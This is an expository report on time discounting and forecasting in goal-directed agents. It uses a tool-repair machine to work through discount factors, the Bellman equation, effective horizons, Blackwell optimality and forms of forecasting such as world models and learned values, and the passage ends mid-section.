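# Time discounting and forecasting in the design of goal-directed agents

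## Background: paying a cost now for a gain later

An intertemporal choice is a choice between costs and benefits that fall at different times. Saving for a pension and servicing a car are both examples, since each takes money now and may bring a benefit later. Economists have studied how people make such choices since the early nineteenth century. Engineers meet the same problem whenever they build a system that has to act more than once, because what the system does at one moment often changes what it can do afterwards. Economists and engineers describe the problem with largely the same parts but often name them differently.

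### A machine that can repair its tool

A machine with a worn tool earns 1 per step by working. It can instead spend one step repairing the tool, which yields -3 in that step. The machine then earns 2 per step for ten steps, after which the tool is worn again and earnings go back to 1.

| | Now | Each of the next ten steps | Every step after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repair | -3 | 2 | 1 |
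| Repair compared with working on | -4 | +1 | 0 |

Repair costs 4 rather than 3, because the machine also gives up the 1 it would have earned by working. In exchange, it gains 1 in each of the next ten steps.

The machine is an *agent*, a system that chooses actions based on its situation. It has two *actions*, work and repair. Its *state* is everything about its situation at a given moment that affects what can happen next. For this machine, the state is the number of good steps the tool has left, from 10 just after a repair to 0 when the tool is worn. The colour of the casing does not affect later earnings, so it is not part of the state. A *policy* is the rule, learned or written, that maps situations to actions. Two examples are "always work" and "repair whenever the tool has no good steps left".

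The numbers in the table are *rewards*. A reward says how good one time step is for the agent, and economists call the same thing the utility of one period. To compare two courses of action the agent needs one figure for each whole stream of rewards, and this figure is the *return*: the sum of present and future rewards, each multiplied by a weight that depends on how far off it is. The weights come from the *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that gives the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in the next step counts as 0.9 today, a reward of 1 two steps away counts as 0.81, and a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.35. If R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later and so on, then

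return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Working on has the return 1 + γ + γ² + …, and repair has the return -3 + 2γ + 2γ² + … + 2γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + …. From the eleventh step onwards the two streams are the same, so those terms cancel, and the difference in favour of repair is

-4 + γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰.

Repair is the better choice when this number is above zero. The number is 6 when γ = 1 and -4 when γ = 0, so the right decision for this machine depends on its discount factor.

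A *forecast*, the last of the basic terms, is an expectation of the states or rewards that will follow an action. An agent can work out a forecast explicitly or carry it in values learned from experience. Everything in the table to the right of the first column of figures is a forecast, because the machine has not yet reached those steps. If those forecasts are wrong, the formula will give the wrong answer even though the arithmetic is correct.

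Maintenance problems of this kind are an old test case in economics and operations research. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through one in which a manager can keep or replace a bus engine. A low-mileage engine yields 1 per period and has an even chance of becoming high-mileage by the next. A high-mileage engine yields only 0.2 and stays that way. Replacement costs 0.5 and brings the engine back to low mileage. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to keep a low-mileage engine and replace a high-mileage one, which means taking -0.5 in a period that could have yielded 0.2. The problem has the same structure as the tool-repair example, except that its forecast is a set of probabilities, whereas the tool-repair machine is certain to get its ten good steps.

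### What will happen, and how much it counts

A choice like the machine's depends on what the agent predicts will happen and how much it cares about what happens then. Russell and Norvig (1995) drew nearly the same distinction in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, where they described agents that act on goals. Such an agent has to consider "What will happen if I do such-and-such?" and also whether the result would make it happy. Their second question is about how good an outcome is. When the outcome is delayed, γ determines how much the delay reduces its value, and "caring" about the future need mean no more for a machine than the size of this number.

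A person can choose badly solely because her forecast is wrong. Suppose a driver wants her car to last fifteen years and would gladly pay for that, but has never heard that old oil ruins an engine. She skips the oil change because she expects the engine to run equally well either way. A person can also forecast correctly but give the future too little weight. Suppose a man knows from experience that a neglected cavity leads to months of twinges, then a long and expensive treatment. He cancels his dentist appointment anyway because the afternoon is sunny, and his accurate forecast has almost no influence on the decision.

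An agent that discounts the future heavily and one that forecasts it poorly can make the same choices. Each may refuse a small sacrifice now that would have prevented a large loss later, and someone who saw only the decisions might attribute both to impatience. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes how economists met this difficulty early. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued in 1889 that people systematically underestimate their future wants, either because they cannot imagine them or because they do not make the effort. Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so that future pleasures look smaller than they are. Both thought people put too little weight on the future because they forecast it poorly. In 1930, Irving Fisher listed foresight as a separate factor, alongside others such as self-restraint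 and the wish to leave something to one's heirs.

Frederick and colleagues distinguish *time discounting* from *time preference*. Time discounting covers any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty about whether it will arrive and the chance that one's tastes will change. Time preference is the narrower idea of preferring utility now to the same utility later simply because it is sooner. A machine that its owner might scrap at any moment has reason to discount its later earnings even if it has no time preference, because its forecast should include the chance that those earnings never arrive.

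The separation matters because experience can correct the machine's forecast but not its discount factor. If the machine repairs its tool and then earns 1.5 per step instead of 2, it learns that its forecast was wrong, but no run of earnings could show that 0.9 was the wrong value for γ. Scholars disagree about whether giving the future a low weight is a mistake. Pigou thought of it as a kind of illusion. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1971 that it cannot be irrational to care less about one's more distant future, since less of one's present hopes, plans and attachments will survive into it. Frederick and colleagues consider this the most compelling argument for time preference. Shane Frederick also tested whether people who feel that they change a lot over the years discount money more steeply, and found no relation. This result suggests that people's actual discounting has other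 causes, but it does not count against Parfit's argument, which is about what is reasonable rather than how people behave.

### Samuelson's formula

Until the 1930s, economists explained choices over time by a mixture of motives. Paul Samuelson's "A Note on Measurement of Utility" (1937) introduced the formula that replaced this explanation, though the article was mainly about measuring utility. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson wanted to measure how much better one situation is for a person than another. Existing methods could show only which of the two the person preferred.

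Samuelson proposed watching how someone spends money over time to infer how fast the value of extra money falls as spending rises. Suppose a person receives a sum at the start of a period and spreads it over the whole period, while the unspent money earns interest. Samuelson assumed that the person's satisfaction at each moment depends only on spending at that moment, that the person discounts later satisfaction at a constant rate, and that they choose the spending plan with the largest discounted total. Given those assumptions, one can infer from the person's spending how the value of extra money changes. An experiment could also measure the discount rate, because it equals the interest rate at which the person spends evenly over the whole period.

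The tool-repair machine shows why a discounted sum needs this stronger kind of measurement. Suppose we know only that the machine ranks a good step above an ordinary step, and an ordinary step above the repair step. The rewards 2, 1 and -3 fit that ranking, but so do 1.1, 1 and -3. With the second set, ten good steps gain a total of 1 over ordinary steps, while the repair step loses 4, so repair is never worthwhile, whatever the discount factor. Choosing between streams of steps therefore requires knowing the sizes of the differences between rewards as well as their ranking.

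Samuelson worked in continuous time, giving a satisfaction a time t in the future the weight e^(-rt), where r is the *discount rate*. A high r means an impatient person. With steps of length one, this is equivalent to a discount factor of γ = e^(-r), so a rate of about 0.105 per step corresponds to γ = 0.9. He also noticed that if the rate is constant, someone who reconsiders the plan at every moment, always discounting from that moment, will keep to the original plan.

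Samuelson wrote that it was "completely arbitrary to assume" that anyone maximises a sum of this form, and he disavowed any connection between his measure and welfare. According to Frederick and colleagues, economists nevertheless adopted the model almost at once, both as a description of how people behave and as a standard for public policy, for instance in weighing the costs and benefits of public projects. They adopted it more because it was simple and resembled compound interest than because of any evidence. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans added to the model's standing by deriving it from a short list of axioms, though he did not regard the axioms as realistic either.

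The model has not described people's choices very well. If people had a single discount factor, it would apply to small and large sums alike. In 1981 Richard Thaler asked people how much they would need to receive later for it to be worth as much to them as a given sum now. On average, they valued $15 now the same as $60 in a year, $250 the same as $350, and $3000 the same as $4000. Taken at face value, those answers imply yearly discount factors of 0.25, 0.71 and 0.75. The wording of the offer also matters. In a 1988 study by George Loewenstein, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay an average of $54 to have it immediately, while people who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year. Frederick and colleagues report that researchers have tested virtually every assumption of the model and found each false in at least some situations. They add that people who depart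 from the model generally do not think they have made an error, which makes it harder to treat the formula as a standard that people are trying but failing to meet.

The same formula is also used in dynamic programming, a method Richard Bellman set out in 1957 for solving a long chain of decisions one step at a time, and in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from the rewards that follow its actions. Rawat explains that in both, a discount factor below 1 keeps the sum of an endless stream of rewards finite and makes the calculation settle on a single solution. Engineers therefore often choose the factor as a tuning parameter, whereas economists would try to estimate it as a fact about someone's preferences.

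In either use, the formula adds up forecast rewards, and the discount factor sets how much each one counts. This report examines the claim that an agent needs both forecasts and a discount factor to accept present costs for later gains.

An obvious objection to the claim is that some agents can pay a cost now for a later gain without looking ahead. Russell and Norvig describe *reflex agents*, which follow fixed rules such as "if the car in front is braking, brake", because their designer has already worked out the right action for each case. A tool-repair machine with the rule "repair when the tool is worn" would likewise pay its 4 on time, with no forecast or discount factor. The claim therefore has to cover the process that produced the rule as well. A designer or training procedure must have taken the later gains into account, unless the rule is right by luck. A fixed rule also doesn't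 adjust when conditions change. If a new supplier's repairs last only three steps instead of ten, each repair still costs 4 but now brings in 3, and the machine will keep repairing at a loss until someone rewrites the rule.

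## How the discount factor sets the price of waiting

Suppose an agent can pay a cost c now for a gain B that arrives after k steps. The gain is worth γᵏB today, so an agent that maximises its discounted return accepts when

γᵏB > c.

Dividing both sides by γᵏ gives the smallest gain that justifies the wait, c/γᵏ. A gain ten steps away must be at least 2.87 times the cost when γ = 0.9, 1.11 times when γ = 0.99, and 1,024 times when γ = 0.5. The discount compounds with each step, so a small difference in γ matters much more over fifty steps than over two.

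Solving the same inequality for γ shows that the lowest discount factor at which the agent accepts is (c/B)^(1/k). *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which an agent takes either 10 at once or 200 four steps later. An agent that waits gives up the 10, so the threshold is (10/200)^(1/4), or about 0.47.

### Solving the repair problem

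The tool-repair machine pays 4 now and gets its gain in ten instalments of 1, so repair is the better choice if

γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰ > 4.

Multiplying the left side by γ moves every term one place along. Subtracting the result from the original sum leaves only γ - γ¹¹, and dividing by 1 - γ turns the condition into

γ(1 - γ¹⁰)/(1 - γ) > 4.

| γ | Value today of the ten instalments | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
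| 0.5 | 1.00 | Work on |
| 0.8 | 3.57 | Work on |
| 0.9 | 5.86 | Repair |
| 0.99 | 9.47 | Repair |

The two sides are equal when γ is about 0.824. The machine can repair again every time the tool wears out, but this doesn't change the threshold, because each later repair brings the same gain or loss as the first, only discounted.

The threshold depends on the forecast. If the machine expected six good steps from a repair instead of ten, it would need a γ of about 0.885 to choose the repair. A machine with γ = 0.85 would repair if it expected ten good steps but keep working if it expected six.

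### More patience can reverse a choice twice

Samiei and colleagues show that raising γ can switch an agent from a quick reward to a delayed one and then back again. In another of their examples, the agent can go left for an immediate reward of 10, or right for rewards of 0, 50 and -50 over three steps. The right branch is worth 50γ - 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72.

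A very impatient agent goes left because the 50 is one step away and so hardly counts. A moderately patient agent goes right because it gives the 50 substantial weight and the loss after it much less. A very patient agent also goes left, because it gives the loss nearly its full weight, which almost cancels the 50. Someone who saw only that an agent went left could not tell whether it was very impatient or very patient.

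Going right instead of left changes the rewards by -10, +50 and -50. This sequence changes sign twice, which allows the double reversal, because a comparison can have at most as many thresholds as sign changes. Choosing repair over continued work changes the rewards by -4 and then by +1 ten times. That sequence changes sign once, so the machine has a single threshold.

Larger problems follow the same pattern. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that when a problem has finitely many states and actions, the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The repair problem has two segments and the fork has three.

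### The Bellman equation

We can compare whole streams of rewards for the machine because only a few of its plans are worth considering. In general, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, so two actions over twenty steps already allow more than a million. Dynamic programming avoids listing every plan by using the *value function* V, which gives the best return the agent can get from each state.

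The method rests on a regrouping of the return:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … = R₀ + γ(R₁ + γR₂ + …).

The bracket is the return as it will look one step from now. If the agent acts as well as possible from then on, the bracket equals V of the next state. The best return from the present state s is therefore the reward of one action plus γ times the value of the state it leads to, for whichever action makes this total largest:

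V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ].

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. If the next state is uncertain, a probability-weighted average of the possible values replaces V(s′).

If V(n) is the value of having n good steps left, the machine's equation for a worn tool is

V(0) = max[ 1 + γV(0), -3 + γV(10) ],

where the first option is work and the second is repair. While the tool is still good, working is always better than repairing, so V(n) = 2 + γV(n - 1) for n from 1 to 10.

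V appears on both sides of the equation, which can be solved by repeated substitution. With γ = 0.9 and every value initially set to 0, the first sweep through the states gives V(0) = 1, because working yields 1 and repairing yields -3. Every state with a good tool gets a value of 2. In the second sweep, the value of working with a worn tool is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the value of repairing it is -3 + 0.9 × 2 = -1.2. Each sweep extends the calculation one step further into the future. In the worn state, working has the higher value for the first six sweeps, and repairing has the higher value from the seventh onwards. The values settle at V(0) = 12.71 and V(10) = 17.46, whereas a machine that starts with a worn tool and never repairs it has a return of 10.

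Once the values have settled, the agent needs to look only one step ahead. It compares 1 + 0.9 × 12.71 = 12.44 for working with -3 + 0.9 × 17.46 = 12.71 for repairing. The figure 17.46 includes the forecast of ten good steps, the next repair and everything after it. Working one more step before repairing therefore loses only 0.27, while never repairing loses 2.71.

### The effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 - γ). This sum is the *effective horizon*, a rough measure of how many steps ahead still matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. A machine that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.9, has the same return as one that receives 1 at each of ten steps without discounting and nothing afterward.

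With γ = 0.9, rewards beyond the effective horizon of ten steps still carry about 35% of the total weight. Some authors therefore define the horizon differently. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses the number of initial steps that hold half the weight, which is 6.6 for γ = 0.9. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the number that hold all but a chosen fraction of the weight. If that fraction is 5%, the horizon for γ = 0.9 is 29 steps.

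At the machine's threshold of 0.824, the effective horizon is 5.7 steps, even though the gain from a repair takes ten steps to arrive in full. The first good steps get most of the weight, so the last ones need not count fully.

A discount factor applies per step, so its effect depends on how long a step lasts. Suppose each of the machine's steps lasts an hour, and an engineer changes the controller to decide every half hour. Each new step carries half the reward, a repair takes two steps, and the tool stays good for twenty. If the engineer leaves γ at 0.9, the repair now gives up 3.80 in discounted reward and brings in 3.56, so the machine stops repairing. The tool and the earnings per hour haven't changed, but the controller now discounts twice as fast. To keep the old behaviour, the engineer would have to raise γ to the square root of 0.9, about 0.949.

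Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode*, met this problem with simulated engines in which waves of detonation travel round a ring-shaped chamber. Their controllers adjusted the fuel injection pressure, and the time between decisions, Δt, varied from 0.25 to 8 units of simulated time. They fixed a physical horizon T and set

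γ = 1 - Δt/T,

so that 1/(1 - γ) steps always covered the same stretch of time. With T = 10, γ ranged from 0.975 for the most frequent decisions to 0.2 for the least frequent, and the controllers trained better than with one fixed γ. Holding Samuelson's continuous discount rate constant would instead give γ = e^(-Δt/T). The two formulas nearly agree for short steps, but at Δt = 8 the second gives 0.45.

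When γ is close to 1, small changes in it cause large changes in the effective horizon. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that moving γ from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10%, since the effective horizon grows from 100 steps to 111.

### Discounting as a preference

One justification for a discount factor starts from conditions that a reasonable set of preferences might satisfy and derives the factor from them. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates about endless streams of consumption logically imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. His mathematics had gaps. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired them and stated the conditions more plainly. The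 main ones are these:

- *Stationarity.* If two streams begin with the same step, dropping that step and moving everything else forward by one does not change which stream is better.
- *Initial-tradeoff independence.* How someone trades off the first period against the second does not depend on what comes later.
- *Sensitivity.* What happens in the first period makes a difference to at least some choices.
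- *Constant-equivalence.* For every stream there is some constant stream that is exactly as good.
- *Tail robustness.* Changes in the sufficiently remote future do not overturn a preference.

These conditions and the usual requirements that preferences be complete, transitive and continuous all hold exactly when a person ranks streams by a discounted sum with a single discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

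Stationarity keeps the factor constant. If γ were 0.9 between today and tomorrow but 0.8 between tomorrow and the day after, moving two streams forward by a day could change which was better. Constant-equivalence, the condition that every stream is exactly as good as some constant stream, helps to show why the factor has to be below 1. Suppose all steps have equal weight, and consider a stream that gives 2 now and 1 in every later step. A constant stream of 1 is worse, but a constant stream of even slightly more than 1, such as 1.001, is infinitely better because its small advantage at each later step adds up without limit. No constant stream is exactly as good, so equal weights break the condition. Someone who favors equal weights can reply that the condition is unreasonable for endless streams, and the axioms cannot settle that dispute.

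These conditions do not determine the value of γ either, since both 0.3 and 0.99 satisfy them. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe stationarity as the most critical condition empirically, because researchers have used it both to defend the model and to refute it. Its failures led economists to develop models in which the discount factor varies with delay.

Koopmans's conditions apply to streams whose contents are certain. Pitis used seven axioms to study an agent whose actions have uncertain results. The first four are standard conditions for choice under risk. Under the fifth, two plans are equally good if they lead to the same behaviour in every situation that can arise. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans for the next step the same way before and after it takes the present action. The seventh requires that the value of following a plan for n steps and then switching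 to something else approach the value of never switching as n grows.

From these axioms Pitis derived an equation like Bellman's, except that the fixed γ becomes a factor Γ(s, a) that depends on the state and the action. If a machine's owner often scraps worn machines but seldom scraps good ones, the machine would have a lower factor when its tool is worn. Γ can exceed 1 in some states, provided that future rewards are still discounted in the long run.

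He illustrates the need for this with an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The low path has a utility of 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50, and the agent can jump down a level but cannot climb back. These preferences seem reasonable. But if the rewards are chosen so that the best plans are valued correctly with γ = 0.9, staying on the high path gets a value of -30 and staying on the middle path -20, which is the wrong order. Pitis proves that no fixed γ below 1 avoids the problem.

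Meyer and Epstein had each concluded that the discount factor can never exceed 1. They showed that if an agent kept repeating an action with a factor above 1, the value of what followed would grow without limit. Pitis answers that many such sequences are impossible. A chess player cannot keep making the same opening pawn move forever, so nobody needs a preference about doing so.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, with its fixed γ, can still represent the optimal policy. For any preferences that satisfy the axioms and have an optimal policy, and for any γ below 1, Pitis constructs rewards that make the same policy optimal and give it the right value. But the fixed-γ version can rank suboptimal policies wrongly, which matters in practice because agents in complicated settings rarely find the best policy. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) builds on this work and gives an efficient algorithm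 for constructing rewards from preferences that satisfy a related set of five axioms.

### Discounting as a tuning parameter

Engineers usually set γ below 1 to keep returns finite and make the calculation converge. If no reward is larger than M, the return cannot exceed M/(1 - γ). Rawat describes David Blackwell's 1965 proof that each sweep of the Bellman equation multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes at most 22 sweeps with γ = 0.9 and at most 230 with γ = 0.99.

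Agents that learn from experience have a further reason to discount. When a reward arrives, the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions led to it. Holme and colleagues note that a longer horizon gives the agent more actions to consider, which makes learning harder.

Experiments by Samiei and colleagues suggest that this effect can be strong enough to favour a γ below 1 even when the designer doesn't care about delay. In one task, 40 items were scattered over a grid, and agents were scored on how much they collected in an episode. Among ten discount factors, 0.938 did best when the items lay in tight clusters and 0.969 when they were more spread out. These values correspond to effective horizons of about 16 and 32 steps. In a task with a single distant goal, horizons from 32 to 512 steps did well, and in one that combined a large, time-limited reward with small ones nearby, 128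 steps did best. Using no discounting (γ = 1) was not among the best settings in any of the three tasks. These were small grid worlds with five or ten runs per setting, so the exact figures may not carry over to other problems.

The policy with the highest discounted return is correct by definition if γ expresses what the agent's owner wants, but it may be a mistake if γ is only there to help the algorithm.

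Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) give a simple case of such a mistake in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*. A robot stands at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 5. It can move one place left or right, and a move from position x costs x + 1. Walking straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, after which the robot stops and incurs no further cost. If it keeps trying to move left from position 0, it stays where it is and incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever.

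Without discounting, the robot should walk, since the total cost of staying is infinite. With discounting, staying costs 1/(1 - γ) and walking costs 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴. At γ = 0.9 these come to 10 and 11.43, so the optimal policy is to stay at 0 for ever. The robot then never reaches a goal five moves away, even though its forecast is perfect and its arithmetic is correct. It sets off only if γ is above about 0.916.

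Georgiev and colleagues conclude that designers should work with the actual time, energy or other resources an agent uses, and regard discounting as a risky heuristic. They accept that a carefully chosen γ can avoid the failure. But the safe range depends on how much of these resources the agent's actions use, and a designer who picks 0.9 out of habit would have no warning if it fell outside that range.

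### Doing without a discount factor

Setting γ = 1 does not solve the problem, because endless streams of reward then have infinite returns. The tool-repair machine earns an infinite total whether it repairs the tool whenever it is worn or never repairs it. The totals therefore cannot be used to rank the two policies, even though the first earns 6 more in every cycle of eleven steps.

An agent that doesn't discount future rewards may also postpone a reward forever. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent with a reservoir of reward that keeps growing until the agent taps it. Waiting longer always increases the payoff, so an agent that believes it has unlimited time never taps the reservoir and keeps paying to maintain it. In a gambling version, the agent plays a game with infinite expected winnings. Whatever it wins is finite, so it will always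 pay a fee to return its winnings and play again, losing money each time.

Discounting stops the agent from waiting forever in some of these cases. Suppose the reservoir grows by 1 per step and requires no upkeep. An agent with W in the reservoir compares tapping now, for W, with tapping one step later, for γ(W + 1). With γ = 0.9, it stops waiting once the reservoir holds 9. If the reservoir instead grows by a fixed percentage, whether the agent stops waiting depends on the growth rate. At 5% per step, the same agent taps immediately, but at 12%, growth outpaces discounting and it waits forever.

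There are several ways to compare endless streams without choosing a particular γ. The simplest is a *finite horizon*, in which the agent adds up rewards over a set number of steps and ignores the rest. The right action then depends on how many steps remain. With no discounting, the machine should repair a worn tool if at least six steps remain, including the repair, and otherwise keep working. A finite horizon suits a machine with a known scrapping date, but without one the cut-off is as arbitrary as a discount factor.

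For tasks with a goal, Georgiev and colleagues recommend letting the agent stop when it reaches the goal. Costs end at that point, so the total cost is finite whenever the goal is reachable, and the robot on the line walks to position 5.

Another approach is to maximise the long-run *average reward* per step. Georgiev and colleagues trace the idea back to Bellman. Rawat describes Ronald Howard's 1960 method for finding the best average, which Howard applied to problems such as when to replace a car. A machine that repairs whenever its tool is worn earns -3 + 20 = 17 every eleven steps, an average of 1.55, compared with 1 for a machine that never repairs. However, temporary gains and losses don't affect this average. A machine that puts off its first repair for a thousand steps gives up about 545 in total but still has a long-run average of 1.55.

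An agent that minimizes average cost can also fail to reach its goal. Georgiev and colleagues consider a robot that receives a bonus each time it reaches the goal and then returns to its starting point. On the line, a full round, including the return, costs 15 over six steps, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step. By their formula, the robot goes to the goal only if the bonus is at least 9. In problems with several routes, too large a bonus can make the robot wrongly choose a shorter but higher-cost route to collect the bonus more often.

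Unlike average reward, *Blackwell optimality* takes delay into account. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Repairing whenever the tool is worn is optimal for every γ above 0.824, so it is Blackwell optimal. Waiting a thousand steps first is not, because the delay lowers the return at all of those discount factors. In the fork, the Blackwell optimal choice is to take the immediate 10, and on the line it is to walk to the goal. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this criterion because, among the policies most likely to succeed, it selects the one that takes the fewest steps.

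Blackwell proved in 1962 that when there are finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. This guarantee fails for the growing reservoir, which has infinitely many states because it can hold any amount. If the reservoir grows by 1 per step, the best time to tap it is when it holds about γ/(1 - γ), which is 9 for γ = 0.9, 99 for γ = 0.99 and 999 for γ = 0.999. This amount keeps rising as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is optimal for all discount factors near 1.

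A Blackwell optimal policy can be hard to find even when one exists. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) study the threshold above which every discounted optimum is also Blackwell optimal. A designer who knew the threshold could choose any γ above it and solve an ordinary discounted problem. For the machine, the threshold is 0.824. But in some problems with chance events, the effective horizon at the threshold is on the order of 2^(n/3) steps, where n is the number of states, or about a billion steps for 90 states. No known algorithm finds Blackwell optimal policies in time polynomial in the size of the problem. In a large problem, then, a designer who sets γ = 0.99 usually cannot tell whether a higher value would have produced a different policy.

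## How agents forecast, and how forecast errors shorten the useful horizon

The tool-repair machine has so far had a perfect forecast, in which every repair brings exactly ten good steps. Most agents have to build their forecasts from data. They can store what they learn in several forms, and the form affects how much they must relearn when their world or goal changes.

### Rolling a world model forward

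A *world model* predicts the next state from the current state and action. Researchers also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*).

An agent forecasts by running its model one step at a time. It gives the model its current state and a possible action, and the model predicts the next state. The agent repeats this from each predicted state until it reaches its planning horizon. It then adds up the discounted rewards along each predicted path and takes the first action of the path with the highest total.

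The machine's model needs only three entries. Repairing a worn tool gives it ten good steps, working with a good tool uses up one of those steps, and working with a worn tool changes nothing. With γ = 0.9, repair comes out ahead in a rollout by 5.86 - 4 = 1.86. If a new supplier's repairs last only three steps, the machine needs to change only the repair entry, and in its next rollout repair comes out behind by 1.56. If the owner changes the rewards instead, the machine can keep the same model and recompute the sums.

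The drawback is that every decision takes a lot of computation. Zhu describes a way for the agent to do this work in advance by learning a policy from imagined experience. Zhu's framework also allows for agents that cannot observe the state directly. A machine without a wear sensor would have to infer the tool's condition from its history, perhaps by counting steps since the last repair. If it miscounted, its rollouts would be wrong even with a perfect model.

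### Learning values from experience

An agent can also learn what its actions are worth without predicting any particular state. Let Q(s, a) be its estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes that action, it receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It then applies the *temporal-difference update*, which Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, give in this form:

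Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + learning rate × [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) - Q(s, a) ].

Here max Q(s′, ·) is the highest estimate for any action in the new state. The target is the reward plus γ times this estimate, and the bracketed term is the gap between the target and the old estimate. The learning rate sets how much of the gap the agent closes.

Suppose the machine starts with every estimate at 0, a learning rate of 0.5 and γ = 0.9. It repairs its tool, works through the ten good steps and then repairs again. Three of its updates are as follows:

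| Event | Target | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repair | -3 + 0.9 × 0 = -3 | 0 | -1.5 |
| First good step | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second repair | -3 + 0.9 × 1 = -2.1 | -1.5 | -1.8 |

The estimate for repair has fallen again, even though the machine has just had ten good steps. So far, the estimate reflects only part of the first good step's reward. The rewards of the later steps propagate back through the intermediate states, one state per cycle.

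A machine that always took the action with the higher estimate would not have made the second repair, because working still had the higher estimate, 0. Nguyen and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to occasionally replace the chosen action with a random one. But learning can still be slow. Suppose the machine has already learned that continuing to work is worth 10, its estimates for a repaired tool are still 0, and each update closes the whole gap. It needs eleven repairs before repair has the higher estimate. With a world model, it would have every entry it needs after one repair and the ten steps that follow.

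Once the machine has learned the values, each decision takes little computation, since it only has to compare two numbers. However, it doesn't store the reasons why repair is worth 12.71, so if repairs start to last three steps, or good steps start to yield less reward, it has to relearn its estimates from new experience.

### Successor representations

A *successor representation* stores how often an agent following a given policy can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each discounted count by the reward in that state and adding the results gives the policy's value.

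Suppose the machine repairs whenever its tool is worn. Starting from a worn tool with γ = 0.9, its discounted future contains 1.457 repair steps and 8.543 good steps, which add up to the effective horizon of 10. The value is -3 × 1.457 + 2 × 8.543, or about 12.71, as before. If the reward for a good step drops from 2 to 1.5, the same counts immediately give a new value of 8.44. Continuing to work with the worn tool is worth 10, so the machine can stop repairing without any new experience.

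The counts depend on the policy and on how the world behaves. If the supplier's repairs start to take three steps, the counts are wrong and the machine must learn new ones. It can do this with the same kind of temporal-difference update, using each visit to a state in place of a reward.

Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, describes a broader family of such predictions, which he calls forecasts. Each one predicts the result of a way of behaving, such as whether a pillow will feel soft if the agent picks it up. The counts in a successor representation are forecasts. Ring argues that all knowledge could consist of forecasts, and describes twelve layers of them that lead from raw pixels and touch to walls, rooms and floor plans. This is a thought experiment, so it shows that such layers could represent the knowledge but not that an agent would discover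 them.

### Written plans

A language-model agent can forecast by writing out what each action would lead to before choosing one. According to Zhu, training on text could make this possible because text is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, so a model that learns to predict the next word also practices predicting what follows from an action. Zhu adds that training through interaction can strengthen this ability.

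Such an agent has general knowledge in its network weights and can take the details of the case from the text it is given. If its instructions say that a repair lasts ten steps, it can write out a comparison between making the repair and continuing to work. Someone can then change either the forecast or the goal by editing a sentence. If the instructions don't say how long a repair lasts, the agent has to rely on what it learned in training about tools in general, which may not fit this machine.

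| Form of forecast | What the agent stores | If repairs start to last three steps | If good steps start to pay 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The next state for each state and action | Change one entry | Recompute the sums |
| Learned values | The expected return for each state and action | Relearn from experience | Relearn from experience |
| Successor representation | Discounted counts of future visits | Relearn the counts | Multiply by the new rewards |
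| Written plan | General knowledge, plus details in the text | Edit the text | Edit the text |

The forms can overlap. The next section covers proofs that sufficiently capable agents must contain a world model even if nobody built one in.

### Why errors grow with distance

In a rollout, each prediction is the starting point for the next, so a small error can become a large one. Suppose a repaired tool has a 95% chance of surviving each step, but the machine's model uses 99%. The forecast for the next step is only 4 percentage points too high. Over ten steps, the predicted chance of survival is about 90%, while the true chance is about 60%.

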